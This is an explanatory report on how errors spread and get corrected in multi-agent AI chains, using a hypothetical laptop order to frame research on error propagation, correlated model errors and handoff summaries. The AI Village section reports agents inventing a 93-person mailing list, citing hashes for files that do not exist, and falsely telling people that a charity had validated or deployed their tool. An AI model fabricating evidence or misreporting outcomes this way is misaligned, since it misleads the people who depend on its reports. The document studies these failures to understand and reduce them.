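In the correction model, every agent has the same e and c, but real agents differ. Yu, Lu and colleagues measured how each agent responds to an error and used the measurements to predict what happens to the whole system. They published their method, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (November 2026).

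REPA runs the same question through the same agents twice, once unchanged and once with a planted error such as a wrong date. Another language model, the observer, compares the two versions of each agent's input and output and scores the differences from 0 to 1 for factual error, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task. The unchanged run may contain errors of its own, so the comparison isolates what the planted error added. From many such pairs, REPA estimates how strongly an upstream disturbance affects each agent's input and how strongly the agent's output changes in response.

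In a straight chain with a single scale, these responses multiply. If the assistant passes on 0.9 of a disturbance, the procurement agent 0.5 and the sales agent 1.2, a disturbance of size 1 ends up as 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.54. An agent shrinks the error if its response is below 1 and amplifies it if its response is above 1. If the error reaches the last agent by several routes, REPA multiplies along each route and adds the results. It treats each round of a feedback loop as another agent in the chain. With four scales, each response becomes a table of numbers, since a factual error in the input may also make the output less relevant.

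Once it has these estimates, REPA needs only the size of the disturbance where it enters and the layout of the workflow. It was good at predicting which arrangements were more fragile, ranking the tested conditions by susceptibility with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A method that related the planted error directly to the final output, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was poor at predicting how much damage an error would do. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the observer's scales, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct method.

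The same held on ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions that Yu and colleagues assembled from seven subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and three existing sets of questions that require several facts. Rank correlations averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The main prediction test also has a weakness, because the observer was told what the planted error was and instructed to ignore it. This may have affected the scores, though any effect would apply to both methods.

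When the researchers put an error in the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average across six workflows, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The mesh, in which agents exchange messages freely, was especially fragile with one of the models, and its accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent. With the same model, the accuracy of a workflow with feedback rounds fell only from 34 to 28 per cent. The largest model had the highest accuracy without planted errors but still lost 21 to 33 points in every workflow when all the agents received one.

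The laptop order is closer to the case where all the agents got the error, even though the wrong number enters at a single agent, as in the milder case. In the experiments the other agents still had the original question, but the procurement agent has only the assistant's message, so every later agent starts from the wrong number.

Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose which agent to repair. They disabled the instructions of one or two agents in a workflow, then restored only one. Choosing that agent with REPA raised accuracy from about 17 per cent to 31 per cent, close to the intact system's 32 per cent.

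These results come from systems in which every agent ran on the same Qwen model. Agents from different vendors may respond to an error in less compatible ways, so the 0.84 may not apply to them. One advantage of the approach for such chains is that it requires only an agent's inputs and outputs, not knowledge of its internal design. An employer could measure the assistant and the procurement agent this way. The researchers suggest that about 100 measurements per agent is practical, which is feasible for an employer's own agents but much less so for a supplier's sales agent that accepts real orders.

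### How the layout of connections matters

Xie and colleagues followed one false claim through six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, including in teams with a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent.

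Their mathematical model has the same form as the correction model. An agent that relies on the claim drops it with probability δ, which corresponds to c. The chance of picking up the claim replaces e and depends on the agent's neighbours. If each neighbour that relies on the claim passes it on with probability β, then k such neighbours do so with probability 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ. For the mesh, the fitted value of β was 0.37, so one neighbour would convince an agent 37 per cent of the time and three neighbours 75 per cent, even if all three got the claim from the same place.

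The fitted values of δ lay between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim. This is partly due to the design, since the notice was plausible and appeared among instructions that agents normally follow, so they had little reason to doubt it. The notice is a fair stand-in for the wrong model number but a poor one for a quote above the budget.

Xie and colleagues derive from this model that a claim initially spreads if βρ is greater than δ. The spectral radius, ρ, summarises how strongly the agents feed back into each other. In a mesh where every agent hears every other, ρ equals the number of agents minus one. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero because no message ever comes back, so the condition never predicts growth, even though the claim can still travel the whole length of the chain. The condition is therefore useful for teams with loops but of little use for a plain sequence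 of vendors. For the layered workflow, the layout most like the laptop order, the fitted β was 0.92, and over nine-tenths of the agents ended up relying on the claim.

Where the error started also mattered. In LangGraph, a framework in which a supervisor distributes work, all the agents relied on a claim that started with the supervisor, but only 9.7 per cent did when it started with a worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100 and 15.9 per cent. For the laptop order, this suggests checking the procurement agent's messages especially carefully, because everything the supplier receives comes through that agent.

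People often quote larger numbers from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team layouts, and report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. These figures estimate, from the text the agents generated, how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not how many more results were wrong.

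The effect on results was much smaller. Averaged over all tasks, a single agent failed 53.4 per cent of the time, centrally coordinated agents 53.7 per cent, and independent agents 63.0 per cent, or about 1.2 times as often as the single agent. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, their measure of error amplification no longer predicted performance by itself.

The independent agents didn't hand work to each other either. Each worked alone, and a final step joined the outputs without comparing them. The 17.2 figure therefore describes what happens without cross-checking, not how errors pass down a chain. A planning task set in the game Minecraft is more relevant, because each step depended on the one before. Every kind of team did worse on it than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. On financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions in parallel,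 central coordination improved the result by 81 per cent. Buying laptops is mostly sequential, so the Minecraft result is more worrying for the employer.

### What happens when the models are mixed

Few of these experiments combined models from different vendors. The main exception is *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025), which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini in the same chains.

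| Study | What worked together |
|---|---|
| Barrak | Models from three makers, in mixed and unmixed chains |
| Kim and colleagues | Mostly models from one maker, plus 13 trial systems with mixed models |
| Yu and colleagues | One Qwen model at a time |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Qwen3 models only |
| Singh and Pawar | One model per chain |
| Xie and colleagues | Agents within one framework at a time |

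Combining different models brought no clear benefit in the 13 mixed systems that Kim and colleagues tested. Those with a central coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points below comparable teams made up of the stronger model. Decentralised ones scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. The researchers call these results preliminary, and some of the systems combined models from only one vendor.

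Barrak built chains of three agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor saw that answer and worked on the question, and a critic reviewed the result. The 673 questions covered programming, logic and school examinations. Most final errors began with the planner. As planner, GPT-4o got 40.5 per cent of the school examination questions wrong, and Gemini got 7.4 per cent wrong. The later agents turned a correct answer into a wrong one in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. In the correction model, this means e was high for the first agent and very low after that.

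The design somewhat favours this result because the planner attempted the whole question and so had the most chances to fail. The rule for assigning blame also counts the failure against the planner whenever its answer was wrong and nobody repaired it, even if the executor then made a different mistake. The finding still fits the laptop order, where the first message determines almost everything that follows.

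Barrak reports that Claude as executor had a repair rate of 10 per cent, the highest of any model in either later role. The published rates appear to be shares of all cases, including those where the planner was right, since they match whole numbers of cases on the examination questions. The 10 per cent therefore shouldn't be read as c. If so, Claude repaired 79 of roughly 160 inherited errors, which would put c near one half. The other two models, as executors, would have repaired perhaps 15 per cent or less of the errors they inherited.

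Errors could fade considerably in a mixed chain. With GPT-4o as planner, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, the share of wrong examination answers fell from about 40 per cent at the start to 9 per cent at the end when a structured handoff passed each agent's answer on in a consistent format. With a plain handoff, about 19 per cent were wrong at the end. The structured handoff helped much less on the logic questions, and in a few chains it slightly reduced accuracy.

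Mixing the models does not explain all of this improvement. Gemini, the critic, got only 7.6 per cent of the same questions wrong when working alone, slightly fewer than the three models together. The test also did not fully reproduce handoffs between vendors, because one researcher had designed all the roles and the handoff format. Most importantly, each agent could see the original question and work out the answer again, whereas the payment agent in the laptop order has only an order and an invoice, which both give the same wrong model number.

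## Whether agents from different vendors catch each other's mistakes

One argument for mixing vendors in a chain does not cover the kind of error that matters most in the laptop order, even if all its premises hold. The argument is that different vendors use different models, which make different mistakes, so the receiver will notice what the sender got wrong. In the correction model, the repair rate c would then be higher between vendors than inside one vendor's system. Each of these premises is partly true.

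### Do different vendors use different models?

Agents from different vendors may not catch each other's mistakes, because vendors A and B can each write their own software around the same model. The assistant and the procurement agent would then look and behave differently but share whatever mistakes the model tends to make.

Different company and model names don't prove that two models differ, either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with Writer's Palmyra X V3. On the questions that both models got wrong, about 22 per cent of the test, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An employer can ask its vendors which models they use, though the answer may change with the next update.

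### Do different models make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions both got wrong. On Helm, the average was 60 per cent. Each question there has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent expected by chance.

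Models from the same company made matching errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also made matching errors more often, even after the researchers controlled for company. An employer that buys the best available agent for each job may therefore end up with agents whose errors are especially similar.

The chance rates make the agreement look a little more striking than it is, because they are calculated as if every wrong option were equally likely to be chosen. If a question asks for a price with tax and one option is the price without it, most models that answer incorrectly will probably choose that option, however different they are. Flaws in the test can also produce agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and attributed to such flaws some of the cases where nearly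 all the models chose the same option.

In a newer study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten families of benchmarks. To account for wrong options that tempt many models, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair would agree by chance. They then examined which pairs shared fewer wrong answers than others. They measured how much models differ using file compression, since two responses with similar structure take up less space when compressed together. They removed the effects of response length and character frequency, and averaged over many responses to unrelated prompts.

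Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers in all ten families, though the average correlation was modest (−0.22). When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for their difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar accuracy. Differences in what the responses meant predicted no further reduction. The method needs only a model's outputs, so an employer could apply it to agents whose vendors won't name the model. But Tieman and Markou tested it on questions with fixed answers, not on agents that use tools.

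If N numerical estimates have errors with an average correlation of r, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities and found an error correlation of 0.59 between different models. At that correlation, thirty estimates are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Repeated estimates from one model had a correlation of 0.91, which makes thirty of them equivalent to about 1.1. Using different models therefore helped, but much less than the number of models suggests. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others, and errors in the answer key explained little of the correlation.

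Results for the best-known vendors conflict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. It cites earlier research that gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 in that study, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports only 0.12 for the same two vendors over 62 tasks, while most of the other models it tested correlated at about 0.9. The model versions may differ, but more likely independence depends on the task as well as on the pair of models, so an employer can't rely on one measurement for every kind of order.

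### What correlation does to a double check

Suppose two agents each work out which laptop fits the office docking stations, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The employer buys the laptop if they agree, so it will buy the wrong one when both give the same wrong answer. The probability of this is the chance that the first agent is wrong (10 per cent), multiplied by the chance that the second is also wrong when the first is, multiplied by the chance that their answers match when both are wrong.

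| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The second is also wrong when the first is | 10% | 50% |
| Their wrong answers match | 33% | 60% |
| The same wrong answer passes both | 0.3% | 3% |

Correlation makes the undetected error nine times as likely in this example. Only the 60 per cent match rate was measured, on Helm. The 50 per cent is an assumption, and it affects the result more. Changing it alone raises the result from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent, while changing only the match rate raises it to 0.6 per cent. The match rate applies only when both agents are wrong, and an employer would have to measure how often that happens on its own orders.

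A second agent is still useful when its errors are correlated with the first agent's. In the right-hand column, it gives a different answer in 7 of every 10 cases where the first agent is wrong. That is well below the 9.7 in 10 expected if their errors were independent, but far better than no check. The second agent must work out the answer for itself, however, and someone has to settle the disagreement.

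### Does the receiver notice the sender's errors?

A receiver that shares the sender's mistake will approve it. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had given the same one, so it overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

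*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Models from OpenAI and Google then reviewed the work, as did Claude in a new session without the original conversation. Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7 per cent of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent.

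This is the best evidence here for mixing vendors, but it doesn't show that the difference between the models caused the improvement. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52 per cent of the errors, which is not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude, although it too came from another company. The mixed pair also found fewer errors than independent reviewers would have. In the run used for this comparison, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, so independent reviewers with those rates would have found about 64 per cent between them.

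The numbers are somewhat uncertain because a program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. In other runs, mixed pairs found between 45 and 57 per cent of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30 and 43 per cent, so the finding that mixed pairs catch more looks fairly solid.

Song attributed 9 per cent of outside reviewers' false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer wrongly claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. In the laptop order, a procurement agent trained before a new laptop came out might reject its valid model number.

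These reviewers were all told to look for errors. A receiving agent is normally told to continue the work, so it will probably notice fewer errors.

### A chain with models from three developers

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of agents built from OpenAI's GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. The agents wrote on ten subjects, including vaccines and black holes, and each agent received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written.

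The researchers split every response into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 for lack of factual support, using reference facts and a language model's judgement. A response's hallucination score was the average of its claim scores. They measured amplification as the last agent's score divided by the first agent's, so a value below 1 means the error shrank. Amplification was 0.84 in the two-agent chains and 0.64 in the three-agent chains, where the score fell from 0.42 to 0.27.

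The design can't establish whether this fall comes from agents from different companies correcting one another or simply from ending with Llama, the model that makes the fewest unsupported claims. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek second and Llama third. For example, Llama's average score equals the average final score of the three-agent chains to six decimal places.

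A separate test of all six orders partly supports the second explanation. Chains that ended with Llama scored 0.26 and 0.27, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 and 0.34, although every chain contained the same three models. Even the worst order, at 0.34, did better than a single model revising its own work, at 0.37, which is some evidence that mixing models helps. But the score for a single unrevised response, 0.42, matches GPT-5.3's average, which suggests that the single-model comparisons used the weakest of the three models on this measure. A fairer comparison would be with three Llama agents in a row.

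The lower score also had a downside. Of the claims tracked from one agent to the next, 35 per cent were corrected and 7 per cent got worse, but 11 per cent disappeared, and in another 4 per cent the next agent spoiled or needlessly removed something true. Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Deleting a doubtful sentence may do little harm to an essay on black holes, but if the sentence is about a missing approval in a purchase request, deleting it makes the handoff worse.

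### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village is a project in which agents from several companies, each with its own computer, pursue goals together and talk in a group chat. In May and June 2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco. They ran on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though people in the chat repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk.

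AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline with a machine-written summary, adds that o3 reported hashes for the missing files. A program computes a hash from a file's contents, so a reported hash seems to prove that the file exists. The recap doesn't show how far Sonnet's empty file persuaded the others. But the file's name repeated the number 93 and described it as an export, so it very likely served as proof of a list that only o3 had mentioned.

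The agents ran on models from three companies. AI Digest observes that o3 fabricated far more information than the others, which tended to take statements at face value and write them into their memories. The Claude agents might never have invented the list, but they still went looking for it.

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a similar, later case in the same project. The charity Heifer International declined to use a tool that the agents had built. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had its own rejection from Heifer in its notes, yet later wrote that the charity was deploying the tool globally. GPT-5, from another company, made similar claims in its few emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails stayed truthful, but it did not correct the other agents.

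These anecdotes about 2025 models show that a false claim can survive for days among agents from different companies, even when people deny it. They can't show how often this happens.

### When agreement comes from one source

The file in the AI Village is an example of false corroboration, which is apparent agreement between sources that share one origin. This differs from conformity, in which an agent adopts a view because others hold it. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, for example, some people misjudged the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer.

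*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for studying risks between a company's agents, lists false corroboration as one of thirteen such risks. In its example, the procurement, product and finance departments each file a favourable review based on the same dashboard, and the approval then records that three independent departments confirmed the result. The error is counting the three reports as three pieces of evidence, and it can happen even if the reviewers didn't influence or know of each other.

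The taxonomy distinguishes this from the suppression of an expert minority, where reviewers do influence each other and a well-founded objection disappears from the record. If the apparent confirmations share one source and someone counts them as independent, the case is classed as false corroboration. Ma and colleagues define the problem but don't measure how common it is, because it was not among the five of the thirteen risks they tested.

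Conformity and false corroboration need different remedies. To reduce conformity, an employer can have the receiver form its own view before it sees the sender's. Song describes an earlier pilot in which later agents could see earlier agents' conclusions and merely confirmed them. The pilot was small and the account brief, but the remedy takes little effort. It doesn't reduce false corroboration, because agents that never see each other's conclusions can still rely on the same dashboard.

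The payment agent in the laptop order has this second problem. It correctly finds that the order and the invoice match, and it does so without conforming to another agent. But both documents took the wrong model number from the assistant's message, so running the payment agent on a completely independent AI model would not change the result.

### What a receiver needs besides a different model

Handing work to a different model helps most when that model can work out the answer from the original material and is good at that kind of task. Both conditions held in Barrak's mixed chains, where every agent saw the original question and Claude appears to have corrected about half the errors it received. A weaker model from another vendor is a poor substitute for a capable one, and no model can recover information missing from everything it receives.

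A receiver that runs on the same model as the sender can still catch errors if it has other advantages. *VeriHarness* (2026), which develops methods for checking agents' work on long tasks, lists several. Comparing separate attempts at a task shows where they disagree. An agent that only checks work can focus on particular claims, look up a source or repeat a calculation. It can also use a checklist based on past failures, which may include requirements that every attempt missed.

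In the laptop example, the procurement agent therefore needs an instruction to check the model number and something to check it against, such as the employee's own words or a list of laptops that work with the docking stations. It also needs to know where each record came from. The security department's approval file, for example, is not an independent check if the assistant filled in the model number there too, because the file would contain the same mistake.

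## What is lost when work is passed on in a summary

The procurement agent can check the model number against the employee's own words only if it has those words. Normally it has only the assistant's summary. In the laptop order, the summary left out that one laptop was incompatible with the office docking stations.

### How the docking stations could drop out

The assistant may never have understood the problem. Perhaps the employee only complained that the screens kept going black during a trial, and the assistant didn't connect this with the order. Or the assistant may have understood and avoided that laptop in its own suggestions, but left the reason out of its request. The request may also have contained the warning, but the procurement agent didn't use it, perhaps because it read like a passing remark. The next section covers that problem.

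Each cause needs a different remedy. A form with a field for compatibility problems would help an assistant that knew about the docking stations but forgot to mention them, while an assistant that had never understood the problem would leave the field blank. If the procurement agent ignored a written warning, a longer message wouldn't have helped much. The log usually doesn't show whether the assistant misunderstood or forgot, because the message lacks the warning in both cases.

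In the best-known count of handoff errors, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 execution logs from multi-agent systems and sorted the message errors they found into four types. Their count doesn't separate the causes described above.

| Type of error | Share | Example from the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption: a wrong fact passes as true | 36.8% | The wrong model number |
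| Data gap: a necessary detail is missing | 29.1% | The docking stations |
| Referential drift: a name or pronoun comes to mean something else | 27.3% | "The same model as last time" leads to the wrong past order |
| Capability gap: the work goes to an unsuitable agent | 6.8% | The payment agent has to judge whether a laptop fits the docking stations |

The shares depend on the tasks. In the researchers' later experiments on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, data gaps were the largest group, at 36.8 per cent, and signal corruption fell to 30.9 per cent.

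Those experiments tested AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and can ask one of them a short question before the work continues. It raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points in four existing systems, all running on GPT-4o mini. For 82.5 per cent of data gaps, AgentAsk asked only one question, though the gap may have remained. A question can recover a detail that the sender has but left out, but it helps much less if the sender did not interpret that detail correctly. The same is true of read-back, in which the receiver restates the request for the sender to confirm.

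### Eight agents and a 300-character note

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules to find out what a sender had understood. In one of them, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the agent has made one further move first. The screen explains none of this. The agent plays one "life" at a time and scores 0 to 5 marks depending on how far it gets. Each life has the same rules but a different starting situation, so a successor can use a rule but not a memorised route.

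The rules of every world fit into 300 characters. When agents received a designer's note of that length, all six models in the study averaged at least 4.6 marks, while none averaged more than 2.2 without any information. So if an agent leaves the rules out of its own note, the length limit is not the reason.

Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered them all with a relay of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the relay received a 300-character note from its predecessor, played, and wrote a new note based on the old one and its own life. The gap between the two scores is the handoff loss, the drop in performance from receiving a summary instead of the full record. All six models did worse in the relay, losing between 19 and 48 per cent of what the single agent gained from experience. For most models, the eighth agent in the relay did about as well as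 the single agent in its fourth life.

Two more arrangements show where the loss comes from. The table gives the average marks of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in the last four lives, on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

| Arrangement | What the next agent receives | What the writer of the note sees | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, eight lives | Its own history | No note | 4.24 |
| Relay with the full record | The record of all earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
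| Relay with notes from the record | A 300-character note | The record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| Ordinary relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |

Each row differs from the one above in a single respect, so the total loss of 2.59 marks splits into three parts:

4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65)

Changing the agent caused no loss (−0.05 marks). Compressing the record into 300 characters once lost 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous note lost another 1.82, or 70 per cent of the total loss. A writer with access to the full record could therefore recover that 70 per cent without a longer note. The share was 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, and 40 per cent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

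The two high percentages probably overstate the benefit somewhat. Liu picked the ten worlds because the relay had done especially badly there, and some of that may have been bad luck that a new run wouldn't repeat. Over all 56 worlds, notes from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or about 61 per cent. The 82 per cent is also high for another reason. Fresh copies of GPT-6 Astra with the full record did better than the agent that had done the original work, which makes the total loss smaller and the recovered share larger. Repeated summarising accounts for about 60 per cent of the marks that Astra lost to compression alone.

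Liu's explanation is that a note mostly carries conclusions. If a rule takes several lives to work out, the early agents have only puzzling observations, which they don't know are important. They leave these out of their notes, so later agents can't combine them with their own observations. The notes fit this account. A fact that GPT-6.1 Sol had right in one note was still right in the next 89 per cent of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. In worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, the relay lost almost nothing.

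Liu asked the writers to revise the old note, to record their evidence, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, but the scores hardly improved or got slightly worse. Allowing a longer note, of 1,500 characters, raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score to 3.83 on the same ten worlds, presumably because there was room for observations as well as conclusions.

If the employee said outright that the laptop doesn't fit the docking stations, the assistant had nothing to infer, and Liu's results suggest that misunderstanding was the least likely cause. Misunderstanding is more likely if the evidence is scattered. Suppose the employee mentions a returned laptop in one session, black screens in another and a new type of cable in a third, and the assistant keeps only a running summary. Each remark looks unimportant at the time, so the assistant leaves it out of the summary, and by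 the time of the order it can no longer infer the incompatibility.

Liu studied five OpenAI models and one from DeepSeek, and each worked only with copies of itself. Liu's finding that changing the agent causes no loss therefore applies to a fresh copy of the same model, and it may not hold for a model from another vendor.

### Six models take over from GPT-5

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested handoffs between models from different companies. Its benchmark, HSC-Bench, includes 739 invented tasks that GPT-5 began and six other models took over. In a typical task from one group, GPT-5 has already updated the address on a customer's order, and the model taking over has to report the state of the order without repeating the update. Other tasks involve tracking decisions about a project or progress on a piece of software.

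Every receiver did the tasks with three kinds of handoff. The recent transcript was the end of GPT-5's conversation in its original words. For the structured state, GPT-4.1 used the earlier conversation to write an organised account, of the same length, of the relevant facts, commitments, finished actions and remaining work. The full history included the whole conversation. A receiver passed a task if it met all of the task's 8 to 17 requirements.

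| Receiver | Recent transcript | Structured state | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite (Google) | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% |

Structured state raised the pass rate of every receiver, and the full history raised it further. But Kimi K2's average score fell from 82.8 to 79.5 with structured state. The average counts the share of requirements met in each task, so Kimi completed more tasks perfectly but met a smaller share of the requirements in the ones it failed. Most of the drop came from the tasks with order tools, where its average fell by 9.4 points. Whether structured state helped Kimi depends on what happens to an imperfect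 order. The average matters more if a person will correct the order, and the pass rate matters more if it goes straight to the supplier.

The advantage of structured state is also less certain than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison but also required the receiver to give the order's status correctly in an additional field. Structured state then did 4 to 10 percentage points worse than the recent transcript for five of the six receivers, and only GPT-5.4 still benefited. Most of these reversals could be due to chance, but a result that depends on one field is a weak basis for choosing a format.

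GPT-5.4 passed 42.8 per cent of the tasks with an ordinary prose summary, slightly fewer than with the recent transcript. A difference in the tasks may explain why Liu, by contrast, found that a structured ledger didn't help. GPT-5's decisions and actions were already in the conversation, and named fields probably made GPT-4.1 less likely to skip them. Liu's agents had to discover the facts first, and named fields can't help with that.

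HSC-Bench also shows receivers failing to use information they were given. GPT-5.4 passed 57.9 per cent of the tasks with the full history and 85.3 per cent when it received the expected facts directly. Much of the failure with the full history therefore came from difficulty working out the current state from a long record, not from missing text. In one case, the structured state recorded that GPT-5 had already changed a customer's address, but Qwen changed it again and never delivered its report. Only two such repetitions occurred in the 114 runs where the record was explicit. In the laptop order, however, a repeated action could mean ordering another 40 laptops.

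### How much does the change of vendor cost?

Li and colleagues also let GPT-5 continue its own work from the full history, and it passed 53.0 per cent of the tasks. After taking over from GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini did slightly better than that, Claude and Qwen slightly worse, and Kimi about 11 points worse. GPT-5 had a small advantage by average score, with 93.6 against 88.9 to 92.8 for the models from other companies. It did not clearly outperform all of them, which suggests that a change of vendor is not very harmful in itself.

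This comparison mixes the effect of the handoff with the receiver's ability. Nobody tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the same tasks from the start. It might have passed 60 per cent of them, in which case the handoff lowered its pass rate by 8 points.

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested handoffs between models in conversations, but not in agent work. One model answered every turn except the last, which another model answered with the whole conversation in view. The researchers compared the result with a run in which the second model had answered every turn. They did this for every pairing of nine models from five developers.

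On a test of following instructions, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. GPT-5 nano did much better when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse after GPT-5 nano. The published effects of the 72 switches average a gain of about 2 points. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because a reply succeeds only if it also satisfies instructions from earlier turns, which is easier after a strong first model. On questions about a text that stayed visible throughout, switching changed the results by no more than about 4.5 points in either direction.

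So the effect of changing vendors varies, and it is small on average when the receiving agent has the full history. Missing history does more harm, and in HSC-Bench, pass rates fell by 11 to 23 points when receivers got only the recent transcript. This is a problem for the laptop order because the history tends not to be passed on when work moves between vendors.

### Extra work before wrong answers

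A receiver can sometimes rediscover what the sender left out. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work this takes by interrupting coding agents mid-task and giving the half-finished program to a successor. The predecessor ran on Alibaba's Qwen, and the successors ran on Qwen, Google's Gemma or Mistral's Devstral. Some successors received only the program files, while others also got the predecessor's full record, a prose summary or structured notes.

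Devstral needed a median of 175 recorded steps when given only the files, 125 with structured notes and 73 with the full record. Across the three successors, information about the earlier work reduced the number of steps by 20 to 59 per cent. The share of tasks solved rose less evenly. It rose by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points with the full record, but with either kind of notes, only Devstral's gains were large enough to rule out chance. Structured notes were not consistently better than prose notes here.

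The successors could make up for a poor handoff with extra work by inspecting the files and rerunning the tests. The procurement agent can't do the same for the docking stations, because the employee's remark isn't in the suppliers' catalogues.

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, found that information can disappear even before the sender's model sees it. Their agent looked for the causes of computer faults in system records. Of the 11,189 results that its tools returned, the surrounding software cut 3,827 to a fixed length before passing them to the model. These cuts were unnecessary, because the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was never more than 6 per cent full. Because the software always removed the end of a result, one list in the shortened results reached the model in 99.3 per cent of calls and another,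 placed later, in 4.7 per cent.

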